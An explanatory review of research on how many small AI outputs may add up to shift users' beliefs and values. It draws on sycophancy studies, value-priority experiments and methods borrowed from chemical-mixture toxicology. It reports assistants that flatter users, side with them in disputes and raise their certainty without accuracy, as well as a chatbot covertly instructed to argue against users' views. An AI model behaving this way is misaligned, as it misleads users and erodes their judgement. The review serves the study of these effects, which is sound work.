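# Measuring the aggregate influence of many small AI nudges on user beliefs

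## What aggregate influence is and why single-answer tests miss it

Aggregate influence is the total change in a person's beliefs or values that AI outputs cause over a period of use. The outputs may be answers from a chat assistant, suggestions in a writing tool, or the order of posts in a feed. One output may shift a view too little for a study to detect or for the person to care about, but several hundred together may shift it a good deal. Most tests of AI systems cannot show whether this has happened, because they score one output at a time.

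*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Suppose the disagreement is a quarrel with a brother, and the questions go on for six weeks. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of what the brother did, and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who saw only that reply would pass it. Yet the replies keep supporting the same account and increasingly fit the explanations the user has already accepted, and the user finds it harder to imagine the brother's side. Li and colleagues use their case to illustrate a risk and do not claim that every assistant behaves this way.

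Each reply about the brother is a *nudge*, a single AI output that may move a belief slightly, whether or not anyone intended it to. A user's *exposure* consists of the nudges that reached the screen, including their number, kind, direction and timing. Exposure can be far less than a system's operator intended. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. The subject never came up for four in ten of those users.

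*Drift* is a change in beliefs or values over time in a consistent direction, compared with what would have happened without the nudges. This comparison is difficult because a user's anger at a brother, for example, may harden or soften with no assistant involved. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same way, for a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline. If users tend not to notice drift, asking them whether the assistant has changed their minds is a poor way to detect it.

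*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when the evidence does not warrant it. Researchers have measured quite different things under that name. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user has framed a problem. The replies about the brother could be sycophantic without containing any false statements.

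To compare studies that use different scales, researchers report a *standardised effect*, *d*, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. If ratings of anger have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one group scores 0.3 points higher than another, *d* is 0.2. Researchers still widely use the psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels of "medium" for 0.5 and "large" for 0.8, although *Recalibrating expectations about effect size* repeats Cohen's admission that the choice was arbitrary.

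### Many nudges on one person, small shifts across many people

"Aggregate" has two senses that are easily confused. One is a sum over time within one person, as when a relationship ends after dozens of replies about the brother. The other is a sum over people, where a shift too small to matter to any one person occurs once in each of a hundred million users. Suppose opinions on an issue follow a bell curve, with the line between support and opposition at its centre. Shifting everyone's opinion by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction would then move about 0.8% of people across the line, or 800,000 in a hundred million.

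"Aggregate influence" refers to the total effect of many nudges on one person. The sum of effects across people is better called "population shift." Ibrahim and colleagues are describing population shift when they write that small individual effects can accumulate across user bases of hundreds of millions. So are Velez and colleagues when they say that the shift they measured, 0.034 standard deviations, could matter in a close election. Neither claim shows whether a person's tenth nudge adds anything to the effect of the first nine.

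The two also call for different measurements. Sycophantic replies push each user towards their existing view, so a population's average opinion could stay the same while people on both sides became more extreme. The two may also reinforce each other. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues give the example of a family member whose AI-amplified certainty about politics makes lower standards of checking normal throughout the household, including among relatives who never use an assistant. This is a conjecture within their framework, and they report no data on it.

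### What a score for each answer leaves out

In a typical output test, an evaluator collects replies to a set of prompts, grades each reply against a rule and reports the share that fail. Even if none fail, the result doesn't show whether the replies push users' beliefs in a common direction. Suppose two assistants each give a user a hundred replies, and each reply moves some belief by 0.02 standard deviations. If the effects simply add, an assistant whose replies push equally often in each direction produces no net change, while one whose replies all push the same way moves the belief by two standard deviations. A grader who scores each reply separately could give both assistants identical marks.

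Fixed prompts also miss how the replies in weeks one to three shape what the user asks in week four. Someone who has come to see the brother as a manipulator will ask how to handle a manipulator, and a list of prompts written in advance contains that question only by luck. Li and colleagues point out that even a test with several turns leaves this gap if the grader labels only the final answer.

Even a single reply is hard to grade when the user wants personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that such questions have no correct answer to check against, so they measured how often models sided with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected only posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On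 average, the 11 models they tested said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. Any one of those replies might be defensible, but it is hard to defend giving that answer about half the time. Pooling many replies therefore reveals some of the pattern that is lost when reading them one by one, though it still measures the model's behavior and not its effect on users.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, in one eight-round chat. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. So a single conversation can have an easily detectable effect, but a one-session experiment can't show what forty such conversations would do.

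Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found in an experiment with 1,099 people that a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more or try less to see that person's side than a conversation with a neutral model did. They also ran a three-week study in which participants held 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. By the end, people with the sycophantic model reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20).

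These two results suggest that a longer study can detect outcomes that a one-session study was not designed to measure. They do not prove that effects build up, because the two experiments measured different outcomes. In the three-week study, the sycophantic group's greater inclination to turn to AI for advice appeared early and then held steady. Among the measures taken after each session, only the feeling of being understood by the assistant rose over time.

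Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, trace the dominance of single-answer tests to training, where raters compare two replies and pick the better one. These judgements are easy to collect in large numbers, whereas regret or an entrenched belief appears weeks later and is seen only if somebody follows up. They argue that a model can look well aligned under the usual evaluations and still do harm through repeated small nudges. Part of their evidence comes from press accounts of users who lost touch with reality over days or weeks of conversation, but these accounts cannot establish how often this happens or how much of it the assistant caused.

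### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

Li and colleagues named the problem in October 2026. They define a trajectory as a sequence of uses together with its timing and context, the system's adaptations, and the changes in the people involved. Their Trajectory Neglect Thesis holds that safety work underestimates harms that depend on trajectories because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. In particular, they argue that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's outputs does not show that the system is safe for sustained use.

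They give three reasons why cumulative harm is hard to see, one of which is salience. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, but a gradual loss of willingness to hear the other side leaves no similar record to examine.

Attributing changes in a user to the assistant is even harder. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, the isolation may have led them to use it, or both. Li and colleagues cite a four-week randomised study by Fang and others, which found no significant effect of the chatbot styles it assigned to participants. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but the study didn't randomise the amount of use, so heavier use could be a cause or a result of those outcomes.

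The last reason is that drift is harder to measure than a single output. An output test has a clear target and a repeatable scoring procedure, but researchers studying drift have to choose an outcome, a duration, a baseline and how large a change matters. The average result may hide harm to a group of users, and a careless search through subgroups will produce false alarms.

These reasons explain why drift would be hard to see, but they do not show that it exists. Li and colleagues write that the comparison with social media identifies mechanisms to investigate and does not establish that repeated AI use is harmful. Repetition also helps people learn, and they cite research in which companion chatbots brought momentary relief from loneliness over a week of use. People often ask for advice in order to change their minds, and after six weeks the user with the difficult brother may have arrived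 at the truth about him. Anyone who alleges harm therefore has to name an adverse outcome and show its connection to the AI use. Li and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no new measurements. It does not count how much safety research goes to each kind of risk, so the word "neglect" is based on their reading of the field.

### The missing long-run evidence

A broader review, the International AI Safety Report (2026), found the same gap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI, and over 100 experts contributed to it. Its chapter on human autonomy, published in February, notes that little research follows the same people over time to study the cumulative effects of sustained chatbot use, and that outside researchers have limited access to records of real conversations. Disruptions to individuals might also accumulate across economic and political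 systems until they cross some threshold, but the chapter describes this as highly speculative and adds that methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking. Among the persuasion experiments that the report tabulates as representative, the longest session with a stated duration lasted 30 minutes.

Longer studies have since begun to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations collected in several waves, with over 30,000 conversational turns and a measure of persuasion for each session. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues followed in May, and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues in November. But the research is still sparse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), also from November, reports that no study has systematically investigated how repeated interaction affects people's reliance on language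 models.

### Three fields that already add up small contributions

Other disciplines have dealt with individually negligible contributions for decades. Mixture toxicology uses mathematical models to predict the joint effect of several chemicals from the effect of each alone. Cumulative risk assessment covers what the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes as the combined risks from aggregate exposures to multiple agents or stressors. Assessors list, group and weigh the exposures. The stressors may be psychological as well as chemical, and the result need not be a number. EPA's *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (2025) offer a common, non-binding approach to planning such an assessment. Cumulative effects law governs what a decision-maker must consider when many parties each add a little. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact*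 (2010) provision, for instance, covered an action's impact when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them, and stated that such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". None of these fields was developed to study beliefs, and a user, unlike a polluted river, helps determine the next exposure by choosing the next question.

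### A running example

A hypothetical case lets us try each method on the same numbers. Suppose a user asks an assistant one relevant question a day, and each answer moves one belief by 0.02 standard deviations, always in the same direction. In Velez and colleagues' data, one standard deviation was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so each nudge would be a little under 0.03 points.

If the nudges simply add and nothing fades, the total is 0.14 standard deviations after a week, 0.6 after 30 days and 1.0 after 50. After a year it is 7.3, or about ten points on a scale that spans only four. This assumption must therefore fail at some point within the year.

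The figure of 0.02 is an assumption, but a plausible one. The eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Users assigned to hear the case for the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for users assigned to hear the case against it. Dividing the shift by those counts gives between 0.01 and 0.02 standard deviations per conversation. The experiment could not have detected a single nudge of that size, because its 95% margin of error with 2,566 people was about 0.035 in either direction.

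The same experiment gives two reasons to doubt the example. First, the example assumes one nudge a day, far more than the two or three in eight weeks that users received. Second, the division assumes that the effects of the mentions added up, and Velez and colleagues found little support for that. The third of users with the most predicted openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. By comparison, one openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as 18 days of the example's nudges.

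Psychologists have argued over this kind of extrapolation for years. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that a very small effect on single events may have consequences "in the not-very-long run". Primbs and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, reply that anyone who claims effects accumulate must supply evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that an effect may even be smaller in the long run than on a single occasion. The example specifies only the size, direction and frequency of the nudges, not how they combine or how long each one lasts.

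## Choosing what to measure and what counts as harmful drift

In the running example, each answer moves "one belief" by 0.02 standard deviations, and anyone testing this must choose which belief to measure and on what scale. If a user has spent six weeks asking about a quarrel with a brother, the replies might change what the user thinks happened (for example, that the brother lied about the money), how the user feels about him, or how sure the user is of either. They might also change how much weight the user gives to family loyalty against independence, or whether the user would still listen to the brother's account. These can change separately, so a study that measures only one can miss a large change in another.

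### Facts, attitudes, certainty and openness

Researchers usually measure a factual belief with a probability slider. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people set a slider between 0% (certainly false) and 100% (certainly true), read an AI response, and set it again. They measured both belief *switch*, where the user crosses to the other side, and belief *shift*, the distance the user moves towards or away from the AI's position. Very confident replies shifted beliefs but reversed fewer of them than detailed replies in a moderately confident tone. Shift is the better measure for small nudges, because someone who goes from 55% to 95% over a month never switches sides.

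Slider responses can be misleading, though. Wu and colleagues blocked the 50% mark to make people take a stance, so even participants with no idea had to pick a side, and a change from 49% to 51% would count as a switch. A surprising number of participants also moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on.

Attitudes are usually measured on an agreement scale, and whether a study finds an effect can depend on how it summarises changes in the ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no such instructions. People changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, with no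 significant difference between versions. But the accuracy-first version moved people 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than the uninstructed version did. People also ended up with a stronger view than they started with in fewer of its discussions (19%, against 26% to 28% for the other versions). The shift towards disagreement is itself ambiguous, because it could come from supporters weakening their views or opponents strengthening theirs.

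Studies should ask about certainty separately. Confidence in the same discussions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, again with no significant difference between versions. But it fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the uninstructed one.

A confidence rating also doesn't measure whether the confidence is justified. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the hidden rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot supplied another sequence. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and confidence in that group rose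 about as much as in the group whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Dropout can also bias comparisons of confidence if the least certain people leave. In the random-list group, 16% never gave a final confidence rating, against 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

Researchers have measured willingness to consider other views with ratings such as the one Cheng and colleagues collected, of how willing people were to repair a relationship after a conflict. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, some participants in that research gave the rating for a stranger's dispute while imagining themselves as the person in it. The rating also mixes willingness to consider the other person's view with willingness to reconcile. A user whose brother stole from them may be ready to hear him out and still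 have good reason not to make up. Behaviour may be a better guide. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people who suspected that caffeine was harmful searched for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". Researchers could read a user's questions to an assistant in the same way.

### Values and why researchers score them against one another

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations and guide a person's life. He arranges them in a circle. One action can often serve neighbouring values, such as stimulation and pleasure, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict. Researchers can divide the circle into 19 narrow values or four broad ones: openness to change, self-enhancement (power and achievement), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (care for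 other people and for nature).

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures these values indirectly, because people may never have put their values into words. It has 57 one-sentence portraits of people, three for each narrow value. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives "It is important to her to have a good time" as an example of such a portrait, and reports that nearly everyone finishes in four to eight minutes. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

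Choices usually involve a trade-off. If someone rates family at 5, we can predict little about whether they will take a job in another city without knowing whether they rate achievement at 3 or at 6. People also use rating scales differently, and a person who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as one who answers 3 to everything. So researchers usually "centre" the scores by subtracting each person's average.

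Suppose a user rates only four values, giving achievement 3, caring 5, tradition 4 and freedom 4. The average is 4, so the centred scores are −1, +1, 0 and 0. Three months later the user rates achievement at 5 and everything else as before. The average is now 4.5, so the centred score for caring has dropped from +1 to +0.5. Centring is meant to show that caring has become less important relative to achievement, but it would be wrong to report that AI had made this user less caring, because the user still rates caring at 5.

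Centring can also hide drift. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object to routinely subtracting each person's average rating, since people who rate most values highly may be more guided by values in general. If they are right, centring would miss the influence of an assistant that left a user caring a point less about everything, because every centred score would stay the same. It seems safest to report both centred and uncentred scores.

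### The Value Compass experiment

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) is the best test so far of whether ordinary AI conversations change people's value priorities. In the study, 200 US adults each completed three rounds. In every round, they read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and completed a different third of the PVQ-RR. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. One concerned a better-paid job in a city where the poster's partner did not want to live. Another concerned a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two hours away while providing most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability.

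The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text, synthesised from the same three models' outputs, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The chatbots were instructed to act as a thinking partner, without recommending anything or arguing for any value. Every conversation opened with the same neutral question about what was worth weighing, so the models had no initial opinion to agree with.

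The main outcome was "personal focus", the centred score for openness to change and self-enhancement minus the centred score for conservation and self-transcendence. Relative to the fixed text, it rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Most of the rise came from self-enhancement. Centred self-transcendence fell, but its raw ratings barely changed, as in the caring example above.

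On the next dilemma, with no AI involved, the differences from the fixed-text group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. Between the second and third rounds, scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the fixed-text group's rose by 0.11. Because that rise accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing, the results don't show that participants had returned to where they began.

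The study measured a shift of about half a standard deviation at the end of the chat but detected none after the next task. If the effect fades before the next conversation, fifty conversations could influence fifty decisions without changing the user's lasting priorities. Researchers therefore need to measure well after the last exposure to study aggregate influence, and at the moment of choice to study decisions. The session took about half an hour, so it cannot show how long such shifts usually last.

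Rahman and colleagues found that participants' opinions of the chatbots did not reliably predict whose priorities had shifted. Seven ratings, including trust, likeability and response quality, together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift. This was not statistically significant, though a modest link could have gone undetected with 150 participants. The result counts against using satisfaction or trust scores as a warning sign. The study did not ask participants whether the conversation had changed their priorities, so it leaves open how accurately people would report such a change.

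The experiment has other limits. The chats took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking could explain part of the effect. Participants also considered strangers' dilemmas, and people may respond differently to their own.

### When the average stays still

The shift towards personal focus showed up in an average because the three groups moved in the same direction. But sycophantic pushes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The table gives four invented users' opinions of a policy, from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), and three things that might happen to those opinions.

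| | Before | Each pushed further out | All pushed up | All pulled inwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| User B | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| User C | +1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| User D | +2 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Average move towards own starting side | – | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A study that reported only the average would find no effect in the second and fourth columns, although everyone in them moved by a full point. In the third column, the average shifted but the users are no more alike than before. The bottom row distinguishes all three cases. Computing it requires only a record of which side each person started on, and interpreting it requires a control group, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, regardless of what happens in between.

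Batista and Griffiths prove that perfectly rational users who mistake agreement for evidence would produce the pattern in the second column. Suppose users are split evenly between two hypotheses, and each tells a chatbot which one they favour. The chatbot replies with an example typical of that hypothesis, and the user treats it as an impartial draw from the world. Averaged over all users, belief in each hypothesis is exactly the same after the reply as before. But as the replies continue, each user becomes nearly certain of the hypothesis they started with, without learning anything about which one is true. Belief in either hypothesis approaches 100% for half the users and 0% for the other half, so the average stays at 50%.

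Experiments on political topics point the same way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models, in which brief sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreement from a chatbot can also divide users. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 336 people chatbots that argued from a political stance. Their reading of the conversations, which they call exploratory, suggests that moderates tended to be persuaded while some people with extreme views dug in. If this holds, a single average would mix two opposite reactions.

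Anyone who claims that AI is making people think alike should specify in what respect. In the Value Compass experiment, the chatbot groups moved in a common direction, but people in them did not become more alike in which values they put first or in the advice they wrote. By the third round, when the average shift had gone, they had become more alike in how sharply they distinguished between important and unimportant values. Part of the contrast with the fixed-text group arose because that group had become more varied.

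### Telling distortion from learning

None of these instruments can distinguish users who were misled by the replies from users who learned something. Four criteria could plausibly separate the two, and each works better for facts than for values.

**Accuracy.** Where researchers know the truth, they can check whether users end up closer to it. They have to check users' beliefs as well as the assistant's replies. In the number-rule task, the chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses used only sequences that fit the real rule, so a fact-checker would have found no errors, yet 92% of its users failed to find the rule. Most advice, however, concerns things nobody can look up, such as a brother's motives. A user may also reach a true belief by learning to trust an assistant that agrees with everything, and that process is harmful even if the outcome is fine. Accuracy can't be used to judge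 changes in values, because no fact settles how the 23-year-old should weigh a life of their own against a sibling's care.

**Balanced information.** Researchers can give a second group impartial information and count any difference between the groups as distortion. This worked in the number-rule task because impartial information could be clearly defined as sequences chosen without regard to the participant's guess. Elsewhere, somebody has to decide what counts as balanced, since nobody can draw a random sample of the considerations that bear on a decision such as leaving home. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral model that set out several perspectives without taking sides, and in two of their studies they added a model that challenged the user. The size of the measured distortion depends on which of the two is the baseline. Giving both sides equal space is also misleading when the evidence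 strongly favors one of them. Finally, the baseline can share the bias it is meant to reveal. Rahman and colleagues built their fixed text from the outputs of the same three models used in the conversations, so the comparison would miss any slant common to both.

**Endorsement on reflection.** Perhaps users should judge whether the drift was harmful. We could explain to them how the assistant had been replying and ask whether they stand by what they now believe. This respects their authority over their own lives, and it can catch mistakes. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a newcomer to Cambridge shops at an expensive supermarket for months because a chatbot suggested it. A friend then points out a cheaper one, which the newcomer would have chosen after a little thought.

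But Guingrich and colleagues also argue that a belief can depend on an AI's framing while feeling entirely one's own. Sycophancy makes this worse because it raises certainty, and the users it has affected most may be the most willing to endorse their changed beliefs. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so people may also make the opposite error and disown a correction because they disliked getting it. With values, the user's judgment is circular, because someone whose priorities have drifted will judge the drift by the new ones. Asking again after some weeks away from the assistant would help, though reflecting on one's values can itself change how one reports them.

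If an assistant with the opposite slant would have left a user believing the opposite, the belief depends on the assistant and not on the evidence. Researchers can test this by assigning the slant at random, and they can test part of it without any users. Naveed and Fain took 1,591 personal conflicts, each written up from both parties' perspectives, and asked a model for a verdict on each version. The uninstructed model told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 25% of cases, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. Sometimes both parties really are blameless, but that seems unlikely to explain the difference of 38 percentage points, since both versions of the model judged the same conflicts.

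This test seems to be the best of the four for detecting sycophancy, but it counts too many beliefs as distortions. A skilled liar might talk someone out of a well-founded belief that vaccines work, but the belief would not be a distortion. The opposing assistant therefore has to be equally honest and well informed, which brings back the problem of defining balance. The test can also miss a slant that every available assistant shares, such as the move towards personal focus with three companies' models. It also counts too much as distortion when applied to values. Most people would hold different values if they had grown up in a different family, and we do not usually conclude that their upbringing distorted them.

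A researcher can reasonably call drift in factual beliefs harmful when users become more confident without becoming more accurate, and when reversing the assistant's slant reverses the belief. Calling a change in values harmful is defensible only if the change depended on the assistant's slant and users reject it after learning how it came about and spending time away from the assistant. A study that cannot establish both conditions can still report how far users' values moved, in what direction and compared with what, but it should not call the change harmful.

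## Estimating whether effects too small to detect can add up

A test may find that one AI reply has no effect on, for example, how much a user blames a brother for a quarrel, but fifty replies might still have one. Toxicologists face a similar question about rivers and food, which can contain dozens of chemicals, each at a dose that seems harmless on its own. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* points out that the possible combinations are practically endless, so toxicologists cannot test every mixture. Instead, they test each chemical alone and calculate the mixture's expected effect.

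### Three ways to combine small effects

The calculations start from a dose-response curve, which gives the size of an effect at each dose. The effect might be the share of animals that die, or the amount of a protein as a percentage of the most the body can make.

*Effect summation* simply adds the separate effects:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

The running example's total of 1.0 standard deviations after 50 nudges is a sum of this kind. Summation is correct only if the dose-response curve is a straight line, so that each extra unit of dose has the same effect. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, explain why with a thought experiment called the sham combination. Suppose two bottles contain 0.4 and 0.6 units of the same chemical but are labeled as different chemicals. If a dose x has the effect x²/(1+x²), the bottles have effects of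 14% and 26%, which sum to 40%. But drinking both gives a dose of one unit, which has an effect of 50%, so summation would make the chemical appear to reinforce itself.

According to *Genotoxic mixtures and dissimilar action*, researchers who study DNA-damaging chemicals have frequently made the mistake of declaring a synergy whenever a mixture had a larger effect than the sum of its parts. A persuasion researcher could make the same mistake by concluding that replies must amplify each other because ten of them shift beliefs more than ten times as much as one.

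*Dose addition* combines the doses instead of the effects. It assumes that the components behave like dilutions of one another, so that some amount of one can replace some amount of another without changing the result. The formula is

d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ + … + dₙ/Dₙ = 1

where d₁ is the amount of the first component in the mixture, and D₁ is the amount of that component which would produce the mixture's whole effect by itself. To make a prediction, toxicologists look for the effect size at which the fractions sum to 1. If two chemicals are each present at half the dose that gives a 50% effect, the fractions for a 50% effect are ½ and ½, so the mixture should have a 50% effect. When the curves differ only in potency, a fixed weight for each component, its relative potency factor, does the same job.

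*Independent action* treats the components as separate chances of the same outcome:

E = 1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂) … (1 − Eₙ)

If two poisons each kill 10% of animals, the first leaves 90% alive and the second kills 10% of those, so 19% die in total. This assumes that surviving one poison doesn't change an animal's chance of surviving the other. When the effects are very small, the combined effect is almost the same as their sum.

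Regulators usually start from dose addition. *Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures in Foods*, a January 2026 review, attributes this choice to the method's simplicity, its tendency to err on the side of caution and the amount of evidence for it, particularly at low effect levels.

### Something from nothing

The best-known piece of that evidence comes from *Something from "nothing"*, in which Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) used yeast engineered to respond to oestrogen to test eight chemicals that weakly mimic the hormone. These included bisphenol A, used in some plastics, and genistein, found in soya. The researchers mixed the chemicals in proportion to their potencies, so that none would dominate, and kept each one below its no-observed-effect level and below the concentration that produces a 1% effect.

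Eight effects of under 1% sum to less than 8%, and independent action predicts slightly less than the sum. But the mixture had a substantial effect, which Howard and Webster put at 20 times what summation predicts. Dose addition predicted it closely, because all eight chemicals work through the same pathway and the yeast in effect received one larger dose of a weak oestrogen.

Yeast is a single cell, whereas in an animal the chemicals must survive absorption and metabolism before they reach their target. Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005) therefore tested the same idea on fathead minnows in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*. They measured vitellogenin, an egg-yolk protein that females normally produce and males also make when exposed to oestrogen. They first worked out the dose-response curve for each of five chemicals, whose potencies differed by a factor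 of more than 150,000. They then kept fish for two weeks in water containing all five chemicals, each at a fifth of the concentration that gives a 50% effect on its own.

None of the five had a detectable effect alone. Each was present at a fifth of the dose that would produce a 50% effect by itself, so dose addition predicted an effect of about 50% for the mixture. Brian and colleagues observed slightly more than that. From their fitted curves, the individual effects are between 0.3% and 8%, so summation would have predicted about 21%, less than half the observed effect.

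Brian and colleagues limit their conclusion to chemicals that act by the same mechanism, in mixtures whose contents are fully known. A chatbot's answers and a feed's rankings probably influence beliefs by different routes, so it matters that dose addition sometimes works for chemicals with different mechanisms too. *An Overview of Literature Topics Related to Current Concepts, Methods, Tools* describes work by Rider and others on chemicals that disrupt male reproductive development through different mechanisms. Dose addition predicted their joint effects well, and independent action underestimated them.

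Whether small effects add up can depend on which outcome is measured, though. *Synergistic Disruption of External Male Sex Organ Development by a Mixture* tested a combination of four chemicals that block male hormones in rats, each at a dose that had shown no effect on one sign of feminisation. The mixture changed another sign, the distance between anus and genitals, but did not appreciably raise the rate of malformations, so counting only malformations would have missed the combined effect.

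Critics doubt how much of this matters outside the laboratory. *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology* accepts that chemicals with related mechanisms can add up under laboratory conditions, but says there is no known report of relevant harm from chance mixtures in which every chemical was below its own regulatory limit. Those limits are often a hundredth of the no-observed-effect level. *A mixture of 13 pesticides, contaminants, and food additives below individual NOAELs* reports dose-dependent organ changes in rats given 13 chemicals for 18 months at between 0.25% and 5% of their no-observed-effect levels. Some of these doses were below the usual limits, but the researchers chose the mixture, so the experiment doesn't show that the mixtures people actually encounter do harm. Similarly, a laboratory test showing that fifty one-sided replies shift a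 user's beliefs wouldn't show that the mixed replies an ordinary user gets do so.

### "No observed effect" does not mean zero

A no-observed-effect level is the highest dose at which a particular study failed to find an effect. That dose may still have one, so the results are not paradoxical. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the level depends on which doses the researchers tried and on the study's statistical power. Small groups and crude measurements tend to raise the level, so a worse study can make a chemical look safer.

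Across multiple studies, More and colleagues put the average estimated effect at this supposedly ineffective dose at about 10% for yes-or-no outcomes and 5% for outcomes on a continuous scale. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) cites cases as high as 25%. The fish experiment's reported statistics imply that the comparison used 26 fish in seven groups, so it had little chance of detecting effects of a few per cent.

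Independent action predicts that ten components with undetected effects of 5% each will have a joint effect of 40%. Rodea-Palomares, González-Pleiter and colleagues (2015), in *Additivity and Interactions in Ecotoxicity of Pollutant Mixtures*, write that under this model a component below its no-effect concentration contributes nothing to the total. As Martin and colleagues stress, that is true only if the component's effect is really zero.

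This lesson applies to AI regardless of how persuasion works. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment had a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations. If an equally precise study tested one AI reply and estimated its effect at exactly zero, the data would still be compatible with an effect of 0.035, and fifty effects of that size sum to 1.75 standard deviations. A larger sample would narrow the range but could not eliminate it.

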